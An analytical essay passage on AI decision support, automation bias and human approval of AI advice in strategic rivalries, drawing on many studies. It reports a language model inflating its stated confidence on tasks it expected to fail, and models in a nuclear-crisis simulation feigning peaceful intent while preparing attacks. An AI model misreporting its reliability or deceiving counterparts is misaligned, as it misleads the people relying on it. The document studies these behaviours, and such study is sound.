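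In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (July 2026) propose a compromise between trusting a prior completely and ignoring it. They study contests in which one team knows a hidden fact and can exploit the other's beliefs about it. In their main example, the Blue team searches for a flag that the Red team defends. Blue has a prior over the flag's possible locations, but Red may have chosen the location with that prior in mind.

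The method assumes only that unlikely possibilities stay unlikely. Suppose five locations have prior probabilities of 35, 35, 15, 3 and 12 percent, and the analyst sets a limit of 12 percent for unlikely ones. The last two must then each stay at or below 12 percent, but the third could rise from 15 percent to 100. Blue chooses the strategy with the lowest worst-case expected regret over all priors that satisfy this condition.

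A smaller example, with one Red action and three possible situations, shows how the methods differ. The situations have prior probabilities of 25, 70 and 5 percent, and Blue has a specialised action for each as well as two general ones. If Blue trusts the prior, it uses only the action specialised for the 70 percent situation. If it minimises regret without a prior, it puts 39 percent of the weight on the action specialised for the 5 percent situation, which does very badly in the other two. The new method, with the probability of the rare situation limited to 15 percent, gives that action no weight. It puts 46 percent on the action specialised for the 25 percent situation and 54 percent on a general action.

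Maximising the worst payoff under the same limit gives another answer, with 92 percent on the general action. Its average payoff over the permitted priors is 0.696, lower than the regret method's 0.735, but its worst payoff is higher, at 0.627 compared with 0.435. The choice between the two methods depends on how much the decision-maker fears the worst case, which cannot be determined mathematically.

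Aggarwal and How then trained neural networks to play the flag game, with three Blue agents against two Red ones and three possible locations. The prior probabilities were 10 percent for left, 35 percent for right and 55 percent for middle, and the probability of left could not rise above 15 percent. Blue scored 1 for capturing the flag and −1 for running out of time. They trained Blue with each of four methods against each of three fixed Red opponents, and repeated this 24 times with different random starts, for 288 training runs.

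The table shows the new method's average worst-case regret minus that of each alternative. A negative number means the new method had lower regret, and bold type marks differences whose 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero.

| Alternative method | Red opponent 1 | Red opponent 2 | Red opponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the prior completely | **−0.183** | **−0.146** | **−0.155** |
| Minimise regret, ignoring the prior | **−0.628** | −0.039 | **−0.059** |
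| Maximise the worst payoff under the same limit | +0.013 | +0.033 | +0.005 |

Compared with trusting the prior, the new method also raised Blue's worst-case payoff by 0.16 to 0.21, equivalent to capturing the flag 8 to 11 percentage points more often. It made no clear difference to the average payoff, and the experiment found no consistent advantage over maximising the worst payoff under the same limit. Most of the benefit over trusting the prior therefore seems to come from allowing for a range of priors, and much less from the choice between minimising regret and maximising the worst payoff.

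These results come mainly from one map and one way of starting the training, and the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. Against the first Red opponent on a second map, the new method again had lower worst-case regret than trusting the prior, by 0.321.

Such methods have a further problem in the release game, where protecting a developer from a hostile rival can also prevent cooperation with a friendly one. The flag game is a pure conflict, so Blue loses nothing if Red knows that Blue is cautious. In the release game, guarding against the worst case means releasing. If both developers follow that rule and each knows that the other does, both release and get 2, even if both are ordinary and would have been willing to wait.

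### Invented numbers

The main objection to these systems is that their output looks more exact than their inputs. Nobody has measured what it is worth to a laboratory to be the only one that releases. If an analyst guesses 3 and the software scores one option at 2.6 and the other at 2.4, an official may treat the difference as a finding, even though a guess of 2.6 instead of 3 would have reversed the advice.

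Defenders of modelling can reply that people who decide without a model also make assumptions but leave them unstated. An executive who would release when the rival is 60 percent likely to wait is acting as if waiting while the rival releases would hurt more than one and a half times as much as releasing while the rival waits. Writing that assumption down lets colleagues dispute it.

The reply is stronger if the analyst asks for no more precision than the decision needs. In the release game, the advice depends only on the ratio between those two losses. Officials may be unable to put a number on either loss, yet agree that waiting alone would be between one and four times as bad as the other. A should then wait if B is more than 80 percent likely to wait, and release if B is less than 50 percent likely to. Between those figures, the analyst should report that the officials have not yet judged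 the ratio precisely enough to settle the answer.

The reply is weaker for large models. Pita and colleagues also helped build IRIS, which schedules US air marshals on tens of thousands of flights, and they note that a model of that size may need up to hundreds of thousands of inputs. They developed a way to derive most of these from a more manageable number of questions, but specifying a game still took a lot of work. An official could examine the questions and the rules for combining the answers, but could not check every resulting payoff. Even a full list of inputs would omit any action the analysts had never considered, so someone outside the team should review the list of actions before anyone debates the numbers.

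## The human in the loop: reliance, delay and what rivals believe

A's software put the chance that B would wait at 0.6 and recommended releasing, but it cannot release anything itself. A's chief executive is the human in the loop and must approve the recommendation first. Her approval can improve the decision only if she has information that the software lacks.

The software may have processed years of data on B's hiring, chip purchases and past launches, but A's chief executive often knows things it doesn't, such as what A's board wants, what has changed this week and what people have told her in confidence. Suppose she learns that B has moved its launch staff to another project. She thinks B is twice as likely to do this if it plans to wait as if it plans to release. The odds that B will wait therefore double from 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability from 60 to 75 percent, so A should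 wait after all.

But if the software had already taken this news into account, she would be counting it twice. The best estimate would still be 60 percent, and rejecting the advice would be a mistake. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, cite a study in which radiologists made this kind of error by failing to allow for the overlap between an AI system's assessment and their own.

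If a person would approve the advice regardless of what she privately knew, her approval adds no information. Rejecting one recommendation in ten at random would add none either. Her decisions add information only if her private knowledge affects which recommendations she rejects.

### How a better adviser can make decisions worse

Lagziel and Tsodikovich model a person who receives a recommendation from an AI system, combines it with a private observation and makes the final decision. In one of their numerical cases, applied here to A, the chief executive has to predict whether B will release, which is 60 percent likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Her own reading of the evidence is right 80 percent of the time, the software's is right 75 percent of the time, and their errors are independent.

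| Software's reading | Executive's own reading | Chance that B releases | Most accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 95% | Release |
| Release | Wait | 53% | Release |
| Wait | Release | 67% | Release |
| Wait | Wait | 11% | Wait |

If she always makes the most accurate prediction, she is right 81 percent of the time, which is better than she or the software could do alone.

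But she may also care whether the software was wrong too. Suppose she gains 1 by being right, loses 1 if she and the software are both wrong, and loses 3 if she overrules the software and is wrong. In the third row of the table, overruling it is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3, or −1/3. Following it is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1, which is also −1/3. If the software were any more accurate, she would do better by following it every time.

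When the software is right 74 percent of the time, she weighs its reading together with her own and is right about 81 percent of the time. If the software's accuracy rises to 76 percent, she ignores her own reading, so her accuracy falls to 76 percent. The software would have to reach about 81 percent for her decisions to be as good as they were with the less accurate software.

An executive who gets extra credit for doing better than the software has the opposite problem. Once her own judgement improves past a certain point, she ignores its advice and her decisions get worse.

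Both results disappear if she cares only about being right. Lagziel and Tsodikovich point to evidence that tennis umpires suffer when an automated system overrules them, and most organisations ask people, in some form, why they ignored the computer. A board can reduce the problem by penalising all wrong decisions equally, whether or not they followed the software. In the example, the executive would then use her own reading until the software was about 86 percent accurate, when following it becomes the best choice.

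### What a confidence score conveys

A person deciding whether to trust an AI system's recommendation wants to know how confident the system is. The usual proposal is to make the system's stated confidence match how often it is right. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows why this may not be enough if the system benefits from being used.

In their model, a user either does a task herself or pays an AI agent to do it. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself takes effort worth 4, and the agent charges 1. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 70 percent. Half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 40 percent chance. If the agent reports honestly, she delegates the easy half and gains an average of 2 on each of those tasks. If it always reports high confidence,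 she can only go by its average success rate of 65 percent, so she does every task herself and gains nothing from the agent.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the model. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. An agent might sometimes even understate its confidence, because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Similarly, a government that follows advice not to act may never find out what acting would have achieved.

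Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this destroyed 68 percent of the gains from delegation, and that 71 percent of that loss came from information that the reports no longer contained. So even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated would lose nearly half of the possible gains. Exaggeration brings less reward when a ministry buys a system at a fixed price than when an agent collects a fee per task, although the system's supplier still wants the ministry to renew the contract.

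Designers can also use displayed uncertainty to influence what the user does. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that people learn from repeated warnings when to accept an answer and when to check it, so the interface should display uncertainty in a way that teaches them to check doubtful answers. In a first pilot with 180 participants, such a design increased checking and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers. Because the interface determines what the user sees in this framework, the approach protects her from a self-interested adviser only if someone other than the adviser controls the interface and can measure the adviser's reliability.

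The way uncertainty is displayed also affects how much people rely on an AI. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model and could check its answers through links or their own searches. Those who saw uncertainty marked on the individual relations within an answer said they relied on the AI more than those who saw no uncertainty marked (0.74 against 0.68 on the study's measure). They also used the links less than people who saw a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer. Apparently, people can take a more detailed warning as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

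### An adviser whose reasons cannot be translated

In the examples so far, the software and the executive know different things but could in principle explain them to each other. The economist Markus Brunnermeier calls this *asymmetric information* in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a working paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers. One party knows more facts, but both describe the world in the same terms. He distinguishes this from a deeper problem, *asymmetric understanding*, in which one party can reliably anticipate how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first because nobody can translate the first party's decision rule into familiar concepts.

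His example is the thirty-seventh move of a 2016 game of Go between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Once the commentators had worked out the move's logic, the asymmetry disappeared.

An executive who has less information than her software can ask for the missing facts, but if she can't understand its reasons, asking for an explanation may not help. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent's account of its own decision comes from the same opaque process as the decision, so it is cheap talk until someone tests it, for example by changing the inputs and seeing whether the recommendation changes as the explanation implies.

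People can still rely on things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. They could do so because scientists had tested its effects, which were stable and did not change in response to being studied. A recommendation about a rare strategic crisis has none of these advantages, because there is no long record of similar cases and the rival may respond to the advice.

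An executive in A's position who had to decide whether to approve a strategic version of move 37 would have two bad options. Rejecting every move she did not understand would lose the system's best ideas along with its mistakes, while accepting them all would make her approval a formality. Brunnermeier's proposals concern finance and he calls them speculative, but his general preference for simple rules and a human fallback seems reasonable here too. A could use the system freely to suggest options, but require reasons that a person can check before A takes any irreversible step.

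### What people do with advice

Psychologists use *automation bias* for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* for rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is good. Both can kill people. In 2003, automated tracking and identification errors in the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents in which three people died. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

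*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had completed extensive testing or was still being tested.

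People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts. The participants were members of the public, not professionals, doing a military task.

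In 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people of similar age and education in the earlier sample. The cadets changed their answers much less often. Their rate was 14 percent against the public's 23 percent in the paper's summary statistics, and 6.5 percent against 11.6 percent in its main comparison, so the relative difference is clearer than the rates themselves. By the second measure, cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

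Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may help. Another likely reason is that the cadets were better at the task. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar, and they are students rather than officers with command experience.

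Better systems will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Consistent accuracy may make people stop paying attention, whereas in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's model, accuracy reduced the use of private knowledge because of how the person was rewarded.

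People also misjudge AI systems by assuming that problems hard for humans are hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it right. But the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on problems that were hard for people, and they lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

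In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to assign a task to a human or the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66 percent of both easy and hard tasks, whereas humans succeeded on 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the right policy was to give the AI only the hard tasks. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a person, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it every task, compared with 15 percent when the experimenters presented it as an anonymous black box.

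A third experiment, with 905 current or expecting parents, used real errors by a parenting chatbot. Some participants saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, and others saw equally useless answers that seemed absurd. Afterwards, 49 percent of those who saw reasonable errors wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who saw absurd ones.

An official who catches an AI strategic adviser misspelling a minister's name may discount a sound analysis. Another who sees it solve a difficult logistics problem may trust its view of a rival's intentions, even though the official might understand those intentions better than the system does. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but newer systems may also make errors that don't match what people find difficult.

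When results arrive late, people may correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 participants command five aircraft in a naval game. One AI system advised on defence and another on attack. Participants played six games of up to seven minutes, making a decision each minute and learning their final score at the end.

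The timing of defensive launches affected the score most, and launching late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, participants often delayed their attacks instead, which mattered less. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser, though the sample is small and they inferred blame from what participants changed. Still, these players had only two advisers and a few minutes to remember. A laboratory that learns a year later that a release was a mistake will have many more decisions it could blame.

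### Language models as strategic advisers

A government might ask a language model to play its rival or to recommend a move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 340 people in a simple AI race. In each round, two companies choose between safe development and unsafe development, which brings more progress and a higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random, and the company that is ahead wins a prize of 100. But the more often the winner chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned.

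Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, through 22 and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If an analyst used these figures to estimate the chance that a rival will hold back, GPT-5-nano would give 83 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 17 percent. In the release game, A should wait at 83 percent and release at 17, so the choice of model would decide the advice. (The race has different payoffs from the release game, so none of these figures is a forecast for it.)

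Even a model that matched the human average could mislead. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, but more than half of its games did not fit any common pattern of play. When Pham and colleagues sorted the human games into four broad styles, 39 percent were cautious, 50 percent were aggressive or reciprocating, and the rest fell into two smaller groups. GPT-5-nano's play was in the cautious group 99 percent of the time. Running one model a hundred times therefore mostly shows that model's habits, and agreement among the runs is little evidence of how many kinds of rival A might face.

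Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano had an unsafe rate of 33 percent when it was behind and 20 percent when it was ahead. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, the order reversed, with rates of 50 percent when behind and 63 percent when ahead. An analyst asking whether a laggard or a leader was more dangerous could get either answer from the same model, depending on the prompt.

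Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but was right only 22 percent of the time when calculating how the state of the race would change and 17 percent of the time when calculating expected payoffs. It was not one of the seven models in the comparison, and larger models would probably do better. But a correct summary of the rules does not show that an adviser can apply them. It makes sense to leave the arithmetic to an ordinary solver and use the language model to suggest actions and explanations the analysts have missed.

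In an earlier study, from 2024, Max Lamparth and co-authors had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a US-China crisis, and simulated the same teams with language models. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts in individual actions and could be more aggressive. The simulated team discussions were also implausibly harmonious. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, whereas a description of the executive greatly changed GPT-5-nano's behaviour. Neither response is a good substitute for knowing what a particular rival's leaders are like. The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, so it is mainly useful as an example of how to test an adviser against the people it would advise.

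*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed, and they signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Such a model could help an official consider how a rival might interpret a move, or spot possible deception. But one model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Testers who used only open-ended scenarios would have mistaken it for a cautious adviser. Because models played both sides, the simulation does not show whether people under the same deadline would have been more restrained.

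### Delay

Approval takes time, and the delay does the most harm when an opportunity is about to pass. For the executive who raises the accuracy of decisions from 75 to 81 percent, suppose a right decision gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Acting on the software alone has an expected value of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Her approval raises this to 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 if it takes no time. If delay reduces only the gain from a right decision, approval stops being worthwhile once that gain has fallen by about 15 percent.

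If a wrong decision loses 3 instead of 1, approval is worthwhile until delay has removed about 30 percent of the gain. Irreversible mistakes therefore justify a slower process, even when time is short. But no delay is justified if the executive simply approves whatever the software recommends.

Armed forces are under pressure to shorten this process. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army unit using Maven, a system that helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Faster information can leave commanders more time to judge each target, but they will have less time for each if they use the speed to approve more targets.

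Delay can also benefit the player who accepts it. Suppose A's approval process takes two weeks, B can see it begin, and B can release at short notice. If A starts the process, B will release too, so A gets about 2, whatever B had planned, instead of the 3 it would get by releasing alone. An ordinary B can wait safely, since it can match A in time, and it gets 4 if A waits as well. An ordinary A that understands this should wait if the chance that B is a committed releaser is at most one half, compared with one third without the visible delay.

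This works only if B can see when A's process starts and believes that A can't skip it. A secret two-week review would slow A down without reassuring B.

### What rivals believe about human control

AI assistance can change what others expect of its user, even if the user's behaviour doesn't change. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, collected 484 valid responses from people playing either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. In some groups one player could consult a chatbot, and both players knew it. Cooperation did not change significantly, but players without the chatbot saw those who had it as colder and more competitive, and in the trust game they expected less cooperation from them.

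In the release game, that expectation alone could cause a release. If A adopts an AI adviser and remains just as willing to wait, but B's estimate of that willingness drops from 70 to 60 percent, B will release. Announcing that a person makes the final decision might not reassure B, because a developer whose executives approve everything the AI recommends would make the same announcement. B would need a costly signal or something it could inspect.

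A player also doesn't always want its rival to believe that a human is in control. A state that fears a surprise attack might prefer its enemy to think that retaliation is automatic, because a human might hesitate or be killed. But the enemy would then worry that a false alarm could start a war, and might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The effect of human control on deterrence therefore depends on whether the rival is more likely to attack from ambition or from fear.

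On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has its own reason to want this, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. The statement may have made it easier for US and Chinese officials to raise the subject with each other. But it included no way to verify compliance, and a government that had automated part of the decision would have been just as willing to make the same statement.

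Verification would be unusually hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside whether a launch system requires a person's consent, and a government could change the software after they left. Even if inspectors watched an officer turn a key, the officer might have followed an AI system's warning without any independent evidence, in which case the human decision would be only a formality. The statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, but AI might have its greatest influence earlier, when software flags radar signals as a possible attack.

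Outsiders can find it hard to establish how much judgement people exercised, even afterwards. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify targets in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had exercised human judgement mainly by setting that level beforehand, and outsiders could not have detected this by timing individual approvals.

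Some later texts address the quality of human control as well as its presence. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in its draft text of May 2025. The verbal US–China understanding of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons, but by Bessent's account it requires only that humans be "involved", so an officer who approves every recommendation would satisfy it.

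Governments could offer each other some evidence without revealing their software, such as how long officers have to decide, what independent information they receive, and how often they reject the machine's advice in exercises. None of this would be proof, and a high rejection rate could be staged. Governments would also hesitate to reveal how their officers can be misled. Still, an exercise in which officers regularly caught planted errors would be harder to fake than a written assurance, particularly if foreign observers chose the errors.

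### Designing the approval

The evidence suggests some practical requirements for a system whose advice a person must approve. A's approval form for the release game might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Executive's view before seeing the advice | B will wait (75 percent), because it has moved its launch staff |
| Software's advice | Release, because B will wait with probability 0.6 |
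| Explanations for B's behaviour | B is committed to releasing (20 percent), is ordinary but distrusts A (20 percent), or is ordinary and will wait (60 percent) |
| What would reverse the advice | A chance above 67 percent that B will wait |
| Evidence the software has not used | The news about B's launch staff |
| If nobody decides by the deadline | Wait |

Recording the executive's view before she sees the software's advice prevents the advice from shaping that view and lets A measure whether her approval adds anything. Kahn and colleagues needed participants to answer before seeing the recommendation in order to count how often they switched. If A's records show that the executive disagrees with the software in a quarter of cases but always ends up following it, she is only ratifying its advice. However, people may defend a view just because they have written it down, and the aircraft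 experiments did not test whether recording a view improves decisions.

Listing several explanations for a rival's behaviour protects against the narrowness that Pham and colleagues found in individual models. The explanations should come from more than one model and from people who know the rival, and the form should show where they disagree.

Stating what would reverse the advice directs the executive's attention to the information she is most likely to have. She may not be able to judge the software's whole analysis, but she can ask whether the news about B's staff is strong enough to raise the estimate from 60 percent to above 67 percent. The entry about unused evidence helps her avoid counting evidence twice. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports designs that make people engage critically with advice and verify it independently. Nobody appears to have tested this particular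 entry on real strategic decisions.

The laboratory should archive the form with the eventual outcome. Parakh and Feigh's participants had to guess which decision had caused a bad result. A laboratory with a record of each forecast and the reasons for it could at least check which ones were wrong, and it could judge an executive by what she knew at the time. The record would also make it easier to avoid punishing her more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else.

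The default for a missed deadline needs separate thought, because the cases in which time runs out are not typical. A may have run out of time because B has just surprised it, so an estimate based on calmer occasions could be badly wrong. A rival that knows the default may also try to trigger it, for instance by flooding A's staff with false alarms.

The default should usually be the option easier to undo. If A holds back a model today, it can still release it tomorrow, but it cannot recall copies that attackers have already made. The default should therefore be not to attack a rival's data centre, but to disconnect a system that appears to be under cyberattack, since staff can reconnect it later.

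Whether A should publish its default depends on the rival. If B knows that A's default is to wait, B need not fear that a missed meeting will cause a release. But a state that announced it would never retaliate without a particular leader's approval would give an enemy a reason to attack that leader first. The state could avoid this by naming successors in advance, so that a person still makes the decision.
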